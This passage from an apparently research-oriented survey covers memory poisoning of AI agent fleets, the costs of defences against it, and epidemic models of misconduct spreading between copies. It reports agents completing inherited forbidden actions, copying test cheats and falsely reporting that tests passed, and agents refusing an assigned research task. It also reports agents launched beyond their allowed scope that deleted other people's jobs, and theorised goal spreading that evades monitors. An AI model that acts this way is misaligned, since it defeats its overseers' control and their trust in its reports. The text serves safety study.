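Deleting the original entry may not undo the damage. The survey describes an experiment in which agents learned new skills from records of using old ones. Removing the harmful source skills restored little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

Complete removal can destroy a lot of good material. LinEra, another system in the survey, records which sources were available to the model when it wrote each memory, and deletes the memory if any of those sources is deleted. When the model summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of the derived memories, and the question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of them, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. An operator who expects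 to clean a store therefore has a reason to avoid summaries that draw on dozens of sessions. *MemSecBench* (2026) counts a repair as a failure if it removes good entries along with the bad ones.

### What defences cost in usefulness

The most familiar defence is to screen text before storing it. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors built for prompt injection. The best caught 68% of poisoning attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attempts with obvious signs, such as an explicit command, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Another detector caught 23% of attempts and flagged 53% of harmless inputs.

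Even a false alarm rate of 1% matters when a shared memory receives many entries. If copies write 10,000 entries a day and one is poisoned, the best detector will flag about 100 good entries and have a 68% chance of catching the bad one. Someone must review the flagged entries, or the fleet loses the information in them.

Screening does not always make an agent less useful. In *MemPoison* (2026), a method that cleans entries cut the benchmark's measure of successful poisoning from 65% to 26%, while accuracy on clean questions stayed around 90%. But results can depend heavily on the setting. A-MemGuard looks for disagreement between answers that draw on different memories. When Ahad and colleagues tested it on company rules, it blocked 8 of 10 legitimate documents and missed half of the poisoned ones.

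Sharma tested a similar check on questions about a fictional company and found that attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time. This version compared the model's answers with and without memory, and used the answer without memory if they differed. The model had no other knowledge of the company, so the check always caught the false rule. It would presumably reject many true rules for the same reason, which would defeat the purpose of storing them.

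Labelling each entry with its source can help protect a shared memory without requiring the system to recognise bad text. Ahad and colleagues marked every document from outside as external and removed certain instructions from marked documents before agents read them. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks. An older system that kept its labels only until the session ended lost them in 101 of the 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Labels can also disappear when a model summarises a marked document and the system records the summary as its own work. A memory that regularly merges and rewrites its entries would have to keep the labels through every rewrite.

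Zha and Wang's system limits what a copy can do after it reads suspect material. It tracks which files contain outside text, or anything a model wrote after reading outside text. It blocks such a file from loading into the context while the agent can still take risky actions, such as messaging other agents or changing trusted memory. If an agent can't avoid reading outside text, it loses those abilities until a separate procedure clears it. Zha and Wang prove that no worm can persist under these rules, provided the system tracks all suspect text and controls every read. They report that legitimate work continued normally, but give no figures. The rules restrict learning from web pages and customers' messages, which could be a serious drawback for a fleet deployed to do that.

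### What SMSR guarantees

Sharma's SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) comes with a mathematical limit on how often an attack can succeed. It has two parts. The first cryptographically signs each entry that arrives through the proper write path, using a secret key on the server, and the read path ignores any entry without a valid signature. In Sharma's tests, this stopped every attack that wrote directly to the database, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 90%.

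Signatures don't stop a malicious user who works through the agent, because the system signs those entries too. For this case, the second part retrieves $m$ signed candidates and draws $k$ of them at random. It has the model answer from that sample, then repeats the draw and the answer $n$ times. A judging model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label. If $t$ of the candidates are bad, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

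$$p_{\text{clean}} = \binom{m-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

In the worst case, every sample with a bad entry yields a malicious answer. The chance that malicious answers form a majority is then at most

$$\delta = \sum_{i=\lceil n/2\rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{i}(1-p_{\text{clean}})^i\,p_{\text{clean}}^{\,n-i}$$

With 20 candidates, samples of five, five repetitions and one bad entry, $p_{\text{clean}}$ is 75% and $\delta$ is 10.4%. In 450 trials under these conditions, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. SMSR cut the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3% in a more realistic test, where the attacker only talked to the agent and the agent wrote the entry.

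The limit applies to each request. If 1,000 requests a day had the bad entry among their candidates, the limit would allow up to 104 malicious answers. The likely number is lower when copies often ignore the entry. If each answer from a contaminated sample had an independent 30% chance of being malicious, the same calculation would give about four a day.

The second part reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%, because a random sample sometimes leaves out the entry needed to answer the question. It also takes ten model calls per question instead of one. An operator might accept that for a question about who may approve a payment, but probably not for every step of a long coding task.

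The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The key stays secret, and no write path avoids the signing step.
- The number of bad candidates stays small. With 20 candidates, $\delta$ rises to 40% for two bad entries and 68% for three. Keeping it at or below 10% takes 39 candidates for two and 57 for three.
- The judge can recognise a malicious answer. A judge that always could would make the vote unnecessary, since the system could simply reject those answers.
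- A malicious answer needs a true majority to win. The published procedure picks the most common of three labels, so two malicious answers out of five can tie for first place. The limit holds only if the system never settles a tie in favour of the malicious label.

The cap on bad entries is the hardest assumption to maintain in a fleet. Sharma suggests enforcing it by limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates. But if copies record what they did after acting on a bad entry, the number of bad entries can grow without the attacker writing anything more, and the system will sign the new ones as legitimate. Sharma leaves for future work the case where one agent writes to another's memory.

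## How one copy's misconduct can spread to others

Misconduct can also spread through a fleet without an attack. A copy stuck on a hard task may try a forbidden shortcut and leave behind a plan, some code or a half-finished job, and another copy that picks up this work may take the same shortcut. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, distinguishes between inventing a shortcut and following one. A model that rarely invents a forbidden shortcut may still follow one it finds in work already in progress. If so, one bad session can lead to many others, even when every copy behaves well in tests that start from a clean state.

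### The epidemic model

The paper's model comes from the study of disease. *Origination* happens when a session with a clean context starts the misconduct by itself. *Exposure* happens when a session receives material from an affected session, and *adoption* happens when the exposed session acts on that material or passes it on. *Recovery* happens when the misconduct ends because the copy corrects itself or someone isolates or resets the session. One session of an AI model can be affected while another is not.

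Let $p$ be the probability that a session originates misconduct at one opportunity, such as a decision about how to get past an obstacle. If a fleet has $M$ independent opportunities, the chance of at least one seed (a session that originates misconduct) is

$$P_{\text{seed}} = 1 - (1-p)^M$$

If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one seed is about 10% over 10,000 opportunities. Over a million opportunities, it is practically 100%, with an average of ten seeds.

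How far a seed spreads depends on two other quantities. One is $d$, the average number of handoffs an affected session makes before it recovers, where a handoff is any occasion on which another session takes in what it produced. A session that makes two handoffs an hour and stays affected for two hours has a $d$ of 4. The other is the susceptibility $q$ (written $s$ earlier), the probability that an exposed session adopts the misconduct. Their product is the reproduction number:

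$$R = d \times q$$

A seed affects $R$ further sessions on average, each of those affects $R$ more, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the average number of affected sessions per seed, counting the seed, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

With $d = 4$ and $q = 0.2$, $R$ is 0.8 and each seed leads to five affected sessions on average, rising to 25 with $q = 0.24$. With $q = 0.3$, $R$ is 1.2, the sum has no limit, and a large outbreak becomes possible but not certain. If every affected session makes exactly four handoffs, about 60% of seeds die out by chance.

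A per-instance test estimates $p$ but not $q$ or $d$. Suppose two models each originate misconduct once in 100,000 opportunities, and both have $d = 4$. Over a million opportunities each, the model with $q = 0.05$ will have about 13 affected sessions and the model with $q = 0.24$ will have 250, but a per-instance test would score them the same. For the more susceptible model, halving $p$ would reduce the 250 to 125, while halving $q$ would reduce it to 19.

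For a fleet that mixes models, $R$ is the largest eigenvalue of a table of numbers instead of a single product. The entry $K_{ba}$ is the average number of sessions of model $b$ that one affected session of model $a$ goes on to affect. Suppose a fleet has two models, and an affected session of either one affects an average of 0.5 sessions of its own model and 0.8 of the other. $R$ is then 1.3, but a tester who looked only at spread between copies of the same model would find 0.5.

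Adding connections can raise $R$ even if the model does not change. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, planted a false claim in a network of six copies of Grok 4.3. The average number of neighbours who accepted it was 0.67 when the first copy had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. The share of exposed copies that accepted it stayed at one third, more or less by design, because the instructions stated how reliable each source was and the copies followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of $d$ and is weak evidence of how readily the model accepts false claims. In the paper's contagion model, adding neighbours would not raise $R$ if a sender had a fixed amount of influence to divide among them.

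Niu and colleagues also simulated networks of 32 agents. The claim reached at least seven agents in about 5% of runs when $R$ was 0.64 and in about 20% when it was 1.2, which suggests that $R = 1$ is a rough guide.

### RogueHandoff-20

Wu, Ying and colleagues built a benchmark called RogueHandoff-20 to test whether models follow misconduct that they would not start. It has 20 scenarios from areas such as customer refunds, software releases and medical records. In each one, the agent has four tools: two for inspecting the situation, one that carries out a prohibited action, and one that resolves the matter safely. Inspecting the situation reveals why the action is prohibited.

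The researchers tested every model on each scenario under three conditions. In the normal condition, the model received a legitimate task. In the direct condition, a user asked it for the prohibited action. In the inherited condition, a different model had already received that request, made the inspections and proposed the action but not carried it out, and the tested model was told only to continue. Because unsafe histories are hard to collect on demand, the researchers used a modified Qwen model with weakened refusals to write them.

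A log that the agent could not alter recorded every action. An action counted as harm only if it was prohibited and the tested model itself completed it, so alarming text and failed attempts did not count.

| Model | Harm on normal tasks | After a direct request | After an inherited trajectory | Increase over direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
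| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

The Qwen row is a separate case because it tests the same modified model that wrote the histories. Its weakened refusals presumably explain why it obeyed 90% of the direct requests, which left almost no room for an increase. Among the other three models, inherited trajectories led to harm in 40–85% of scenarios, 30 to 45 percentage points more than direct requests did. DeepSeek moved from no harm to harm in nine scenarios and GLM-5.3 in seven, and neither moved from harm to no harm in any scenario.

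The researchers tested two further models with the history in a different format and found the same pattern. One of them, GPT-5.5, which they accessed through a third party, did harm in 21% of valid runs after a direct request and 53% after an inherited trajectory.

A model's refusal of a harmful request is therefore weak evidence that it will abandon the same plan when someone else has half completed it. Wu, Ying and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a predecessor's intention as approval, that it may tend to finish whatever it finds under way, or that the sound inspection results may make the unsound action that follows them seem more credible. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the model received the intention, the unfinished work and the inspection results together.

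GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 40% of runs when given the full history, but in 5%, 20% and 5% when given roughly the first 25%, 50% and 75% of it. All six harmful runs with shortened histories were among the 22 in which the history still contained a complete tool call. In the other 38, it broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. DeepSeek did no harm with any of the shortened histories but did harm in 85% of runs with the full one. A concrete next step, such as a complete tool call, may matter more than the amount of history before it, though nobody varied the two independently.

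DeepSeek caused no harm in those 60 runs, but it didn't recover either, because it never resolved the matter safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the matter unresolved in the other 38.

None of the harm rates can be put into the formula for $R$. A modified model wrote every history, and each model ran each scenario only once per condition. The experiment stopped after a single handoff, so it did not test whether an affected copy would pass the misconduct on, and Wu, Ying and colleagues observed no outbreak. The tested model also received the history as its own preceding work, which is probably stronger exposure than finding a teammate's note. The paper's separate audit of test harnesses does not provide a value for $d$, because it found only that some supposedly isolated runs could exchange data. Even the low rates on normal tasks do not rule out rare harm, since 20 runs without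 harm are compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

### What happens between unmodified models

Newer models handle inherited sessions better, but not as well as sessions they start themselves. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sessions in which a weaker model had already cheated on a coding test, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. To pass, a model had to repair the work and report it honestly. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Takeover pass rates ranged from 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for Gemini 4 Argon.

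In 44 of 165 coding takeovers, the predecessor's cheat was still in the final code, often even though the model had seen it. In one case, Opus 5.5 called the faulty test a typo, kept the line that satisfied it and reported that all tests passed, while GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and left the test failing. Leaving a cheat in place is different from committing a new one, and in the epidemic model it mainly raises $d$, because the cheat stays where more copies can find it.

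*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes much closer to observing an outbreak. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade working around the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the agents ran on an ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared file of everyone's earlier code, 94% of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Testing agents one at a time would have missed this effect.

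Models differed greatly in how readily they copied a cheat. When the file contained one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A model's tendency to cheat without an example also depended on what it read. When single agents read one extra sentence, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

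Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the file also cheated. Operators who store failed attempts for later copies to learn from may therefore spread the cheating, because a rejected cheat still shows how it was done. In this case, the cheat passed the test when every honest solution failed.

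Vaid then built networks of 256 agents where each saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents followed the planted cheater. So the same model in the same kind of network can be above the threshold on one task and far below it on another.

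The spread of cheating also depends on how an agent learns of the earlier example. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then met a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with no example. When a fresh agent received only its predecessor's written notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%, so notes passed on very little of the tendency to cheat in this experiment.

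Stores that keep whole solutions may spread more misconduct. In the Meta study *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks, then showed the results to unmodified models. In one set-up, an agent saw several of the previous agent's solutions to other tasks, then wrote its own. Its passing solutions went to the next agent, so the trained cheater directly influenced only the first step.

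Their formula for $R$ brings in the model's ability. Suppose a small share $x$ of the solutions in circulation are cheats and each agent sees $k$ solutions. The chance of seeing one cheat is about $kx$. If an agent that sees one cheats with probability $\theta$, and an agent that sees none passes honestly with probability $u$, the share of cheats among the next agent's passing solutions is about

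$$x' = \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x, \quad \text{so} \quad R = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

With $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, $R$ is 0.63 on tasks that the agent solves 80% of the time and 1.25 on tasks that it solves 40% of the time. $R$ is lower on easier tasks because honest solutions crowd out the cheats. The chains roughly matched this prediction. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats over the full set of tasks, but cheating persisted in several chains on hard tasks. It grew in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that began with one of the two cheating models, where the estimate of $R$ was above 1 when the code included comments justifying the cheat.

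Those comments became more common and more persuasive with each step. The researchers took the agent from the sixth step of such a chain and had it share a memory of past solutions and test results with other models. The table shows the proportion of the other models' solutions that were cheats.

| Model sharing the memory | With the original cheating model | With the agent from the sixth step |
|---|---|---|
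| Qwen3-235B | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.0% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The sixth agent was a far more capable model than the original, so better code may account for part of the difference. Either way, $q$ measured with the first version of the cheat would have been too low for the later one. An early measurement can also be too high for later versions, as with the planted messages that degraded when assistants reworded them.

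Some evidence suggests that contagion is weaker. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put a scripted teammate into 420 teams of three agents, across seven models. When the teammate announced that it had cheated, 66.2% of the agents cheated, compared with 62.9% when it said nothing. When it announced that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, 55.7% cheated, so the honest example shifted the average about twice as far as the dishonest one.

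This result is compatible with Vaid's. Most agents in Ozer and colleagues' experiment cheated without encouragement, perhaps because their instructions mentioned three failed attempts and criticism from the team lead, so a bad example made little difference. Ozer and colleagues found that the teammate influenced only models that had not already decided whether to cheat. The teammate also described its cheat in a sentence, whereas Vaid's agents could read working code, often with a label showing that the system had accepted it. The danger seems greatest when a model that seldom cheats on its own can see a method that works and a sign that the method is acceptable.

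### Where the comparison with disease fails

The formula $R = dq$ describes misconduct that passes from one session to the next. A note in a store that every session reads is instead a single common source, like a contaminated well. If 1,000 sessions a day read the note and 5% act on it, 50 sessions a day go wrong. As long as those sessions write nothing new, the number stays at 50 a day, and it falls to zero once the note is deleted. Calling this an $R$ of 50 would wrongly suggest that each of the 50 sessions will affect 50 more.

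If the affected sessions add notes of their own, the number of affected sessions can multiply, but $d$ then depends on how long the notes last. Ending a session after ten minutes does little to limit the spread if its note remains available for a month.

Common causes can also look like contagion. Copies with the same weights may independently invent the same shortcut when they meet the same obstacle. The seeds then arrive in clusters, and the formula for $P_{\text{seed}}$ no longer holds. Some agents in Vaid's networks cheated before any neighbour had. In a follow-up where there was no cheat to copy, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those who saw an empty file. An operator who finds 50 sessions cheating on one afternoon can't tell from the timing whether the cheat spread between them or a broken test led each one to cheat independently.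 Logs of what each session had read before it cheated would help to distinguish the two.

The model also keeps $q$ the same at every exposure, but a copy may be more likely to join in when it sees several others doing it. Averages also hide differences in how much each affected copy spreads the behavior. In the document-sharing simulations described earlier, most affected assistants passed the message to nobody, and a few did most of the spreading.

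A session is susceptible again as soon as somebody resets it. Many human epidemics slow down because people who have recovered can't catch the disease again for a while, but reset sessions have no such immunity, and a busy fleet starts thousands of new susceptible sessions every day. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, $R$ fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out, but that was a fixed group of assistants with lasting memories. Spread has no such limit in a fleet that keeps starting new sessions and keeps the harmful entry in its store.

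An operator can warn every copy at once. *Mind Viruses* rates deliberately built self-spreading ideas as a real but currently limited risk, partly because a brief warning gave near-total protection. Warnings between agents also worked in Vaid's experiments if they came early enough. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels on their work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A warning from one honest teammate cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the file already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

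## The argument that misaligned goals could spread after release

Most of the cheating in those experiments spread without any copy trying to spread it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research has argued since 2025 that a copy could also acquire a goal that gives it a reason to influence other copies. Such a goal might then take over a fleet even if the model had passed every test before release. Mallen calls this memetic spread, because the goal would pass between copies much as ideas do between people.

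### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

- In rare situations, some copies adopt a harmful long-term goal, although the model behaves well nearly everywhere else.
- A long-term goal gives a copy a reason to make later copies share it, because they can keep working towards it after the session ends.
- Shared state gives the copy a way to do this.
- Tests before release include too few of the rare situations to reveal the problem.

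If all four are true, a disposition that was rare at release could spread during deployment until most copies work against the developer, whatever their task. Mallen calls that end state consistent adversarial misalignment.

The 2025 essay illustrates this with a copy that dislikes how its developer treats the welfare of AI systems. Most of the time the copy does something trivial about it, such as replacing filler text with pleasanter filler. Occasionally it writes a note, in a memory that people can't read, to make later copies care more about the subject. As these notes accumulate, the concern grows into a lasting value, strong enough that copies try to gain power over the company. Mallen concedes that the original motive might be justifiable.

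A test could miss the start of this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one session in ten million produces such a goal. An audit of 100,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million sessions a day will produce one every ten days on average. The goal then stays rare if its reproduction number is well below 1. The software and the task determine that number for an accidental cheat, but a copy with a long-term goal may try to raise it by writing more notes, or more persuasive ones.

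### How this differs from deception learned in training

Much of the research on deceptive AI concerns a model that acquires a hidden goal in training and behaves well in tests so that nobody corrects it. To succeed, that model has to recognise nearly every test and keep its goal hidden throughout. In the scenario Mallen describes in a 2026 essay for Redwood Research, the model has no such goal when the developer tests it, so it does well without hiding anything. Mallen therefore suggests that spread after release could become possible at a lower level of capability than this deception requires, and describes it as the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment.

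Spreading after release removes only some of the obstacles to a misaligned goal. Copies that spread the goal still have to avoid detection by the people and programs monitoring the deployment. Each new copy also starts out well behaved, so it might report a suspicious note instead of obeying it. And because the weights are still sound, the developer can restore the model that passed the tests by clearing the shared state, which wouldn't work for deception learned in training. But this would come too late if the copies had already influenced the training of the next model, which is one of the outcomes Mallen worries about.

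### Whether copies form long-term goals

Models misbehave badly in some situations and hardly at all in others. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The exercise ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. An unusual situation can therefore produce failures in about one run in five.

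The behavior Anthropic has reported does not amount to a long-term goal. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that occasionally ignored instructions and common sense when it hit a technical obstacle, usually to finish its assigned task. In fewer than two completions per million, the model was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice. Anthropic found no sign that the model had a coherent goal of its own. Its September review of the cybersecurity incidents likewise described recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task.

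Mallen gives two reasons why long-term goals might still appear. An unusually ambitious real-world assignment could lead a copy to consider strategies that would make no sense in a test, where there are no extra computers to acquire and nobody to win over. More capable models might also reflect on their goals. Mallen cites no observed case of either, and this premise has the least evidence.

The claim that a copy with a long-term goal would recruit later copies needs less evidence, since almost any lasting project benefits from more workers. It doesn't apply to a copy that cares only about its current task. Mallen points out that such a copy may take bigger risks of being caught, because it gains nothing by waiting for a better moment. If short-term goals are more common, developers should see many clumsy failures before they see one from a patient copy.

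### What audits can miss

Anthropic largely agrees with its critic about the limits of testing. It writes that an assessment generally can't cover every situation that may arise in deployment, and so can't rule out misalignment that appears only in some of them. To reduce this gap, it included data from real pilot use inside the company, which probably contained opportunities for all the kinds of harm it was worried about. It expects most of the remaining risk to come from changes in how staff use the model, such as new internal software that brings out behaviour nobody has seen before.

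The case of Mythos Preview supports this caution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. A longer review might have found more. But the behaviour was found through monitoring, so a problem that the review misses may still be found soon afterwards.

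### Grok and MechaHitler

Mallen's real example is Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers users publicly on X. For a period in July 2025, Grok often referred to itself as MechaHitler. In Mallen's account, a trait that began as a fluke spread during deployment through public posts, which served as the shared state.

xAI gave a different explanation at the time. It blamed a change to Grok's instructions that had led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering. All copies received those instructions, so many of them could have gone wrong together without any influence on one another. There is better evidence of transmission from a few days later, when xAI reported that a newer version, asked for its surname, had searched the web, found the viral posts about MechaHitler and given that as its answer.

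The Grok episode shows that an odd trait can pass from one copy to another, and even to a newer model, through public text that nobody intended as a memory. Nothing in it suggests that Grok was pursuing a goal or trying to influence later copies. The failure was also very conspicuous, and xAI intervened within days. Mallen adds that a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, has sometimes seen milder versions of this when working with Claude.

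### The shared notebook

A less famous case from 2026 resembles Mallen's welfare example more closely. Anthropic had assigned several agents to look for training data that would make a model misaligned and that human reviewers probably wouldn't flag. The agents worked autonomously and shared a notebook. One expressed discomfort about the task and recorded its objection in the notebook, and others then did the same, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic considered the episode worrying because such patterns could cause more serious problems if they spread widely.

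The agents would improve existing methods but refused to invent new ones, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report. The company found out three days later, when somebody read the notebook by hand. Mowshowitz thinks the process was mostly at fault, because the task could easily serve bad purposes and a model needs some way to refuse openly.

Here a value judgement apparently passed between copies through a shared store and changed how they worked. However, the agents all had the same weights and the same uncomfortable task, so some might have objected without reading the note. They objected to their current task, and they did so in plain language where people could find it. The case supports the premise that values can spread through shared state, but it is not evidence of a long-term goal.

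### Selection among notes

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights towards whatever scored well, which can produce tendencies that nobody intended. Selection among text notes is probably a much weaker pressure than training. The model that reads the notes keeps its trained character, so a harmful note has to change a well-behaved copy's behavior anew in every session. In the cheating experiments described earlier, a predecessor's notes passed on very little of its tendency to cheat.

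Selection among notes should also favour quick results. A store that keeps whatever helped with a one-day task can go through 365 rounds of selection a year, but only two if it selects for benefits that take six months to appear. Notes that encourage sloppy work or cheating should therefore spread long before notes that encourage long-term ambition. A related objection is that the traits that make a model easy to turn towards long-term scheming would probably have shown up in training, where the pressure is stronger. A model that finishes training without such goals is then less likely to pick them up from text.

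These objections are strong against a version of the argument in which harmful goals emerge because the store happens to favour them. They are weaker against the version Mallen mainly has in mind, where a goal arises in one copy for some other reason and that copy deliberately spreads it. A copy also has more reason to think ahead in deployment than in training, because its project continues and later copies can advance or undo it, whereas a training exercise usually disappears when it ends. The comparison would change again if developers replaced text notes with memories that people can't read, or kept training the weights during use.

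Mallen called the threat speculative in 2025 partly because nobody knew through what medium values would spread. By late 2026 the medium is clearer, because companies sell shared memory as a product. The Grok and notebook cases are at most partial examples.

### Channels that people can read

Anthropic's main reply is in section 5.5.3 of the Mythos Preview report. A copy that became misaligned in some unusual situation could try to pass its goal to other sessions, but it would have to use code, internal messages or posts that it asked employees to make. Automated monitors or employees read all of this text. Anthropic argues that if a substantial piece of unusual text reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably come across it. It also expects the first attempt to spread a goal either to fail or to produce misbehaviour that is easy to detect.

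The chance that somebody notices the message depends on how many sessions receive it and how closely people look. If each session independently has a 1% chance of bringing it to somebody's attention, the chance that at least one person notices is 95% for 300 sessions but only about 10% for ten. If each session's chance is 0.1%, the chance for 300 sessions is only 26%. These per-session chances are illustrative, and assuming independence overstates the chance of detection, because a note that looks routine to one reader will probably look routine to the next.

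Anthropic limits its claim to attacks that take days and to damage that can be repaired. Noticing an attack may also take days, since nobody read the notebook for three days even though people could have read it at any time. Monitoring can also have accidental gaps. Mowshowitz describes another incident from the August report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task and it started other agents on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and Anthropic discovered them because they deleted other people's jobs, apparently by mistake.

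Channels outside the company get even less monitoring. Anthropic rated the risk of goals spreading through them as low, partly because only a small group of customers had access to Mythos Preview, but that reason doesn't apply to models on general release. Anthropic also pointed out that a goal spreading back into the company from outside would face the same oversight as one that had started inside.

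Mallen broadly accepts section 5.5.3 as a description of the model it covers, but doubts that failed attempts will always provide a warning. Copies that see no good opportunity to spread a goal may not try, so attempts could cluster where they are most likely to work. Mallen also worries, to a lesser degree, that a tendency might pass through text that never states it, but expects that in current models any serious misbehaviour this produced would be noticeable even if its cause was not.

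### Planning over long periods

In April 2026, much of the reassurance came from the model's limited abilities. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview did not usually show enough care and strategic competence to plan a way around the company's monitoring and security. Mallen largely agreed, and considered spread after release quite unlikely with the models of the time because they were unreliable, bad at stealth and weak at long-term planning. However, Mallen expected models to overcome these limits soon.

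The claim that models lack persistence and coordination has already weakened. In the cybersecurity incidents, single copies worked on a task for many hours. In July, agents in an OpenAI test coordinated through a message board that nobody had meant to give them, as the next section describes. It would be hard to maintain at the end of 2026 that models can't follow a plan for more than a short time. But those efforts all served a task or a test score, and a plan to change a fleet's goals would have to last for weeks, across many sessions with fresh contexts.

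The objection is harder to dismiss for concealment, which is a separate ability. The first of eight claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. The evidence is that the models do badly on tests of whether they can reason without writing it down, disguise their actions and choose when to act. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but objects to the evidence, since a model good at concealment might also recognise the tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

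A developer could also argue that if earlier deployments showed no attempt to spread goals, a slightly better model in a similar setting probably won't attempt it either. Mallen considers this continuity argument reasonable for small steps but weaker as capability grows, because capability would make the spread possible. Anthropic had already given its own continuity argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which it found to be a bigger jump over Claude Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been over their predecessors.

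### What developers' reports cover

Mallen reviewed the safety documents of five companies in 2026 and found that only Anthropic's Mythos Preview report discussed misalignment spreading during a deployment. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control of the model but didn't mention spread. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 contained relevant evidence, for example on monitoring, but didn't analyze the threat. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 had no substantive analysis of loss of control, even though Grok had provided the best-known example of such spread.

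Anthropic began covering this topic slightly earlier than this review implies. Two of its February 2026 reports, a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 and a general risk report, already had sections with the same title as section 5.5.3. Mallen's complaint about the April version was that none of the later sections referred to it, including those that set the overall level of risk. Mallen asked Anthropic to add spread between copies to its list of risk pathways, the specific routes to serious harm that each report covers.

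The August report has no separate section on spread in its chapter on misalignment and does not list spread among its eight pathways. The closest pathway is a persistent rogue deployment inside the company, in which copies keep running without permission or oversight. Mallen considers this too narrow because a goal can also spread among copies that are running with permission. The report rates the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as low, but acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The notebook episode appears much later, in a chapter on failures of safety processes.

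Anthropic also raised its overall rating of misalignment risk in August, from very low to low, and repeated the new rating in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. Copies had acted alone in those incidents, so the change is weak evidence of Anthropic's view on whether misaligned goals could spread.

Outside reviewers have started to examine related risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the August chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test the company's reasoning but couldn't search its shared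 stores for goals that had begun to spread.

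## Test runs that shared information against their designers' intent

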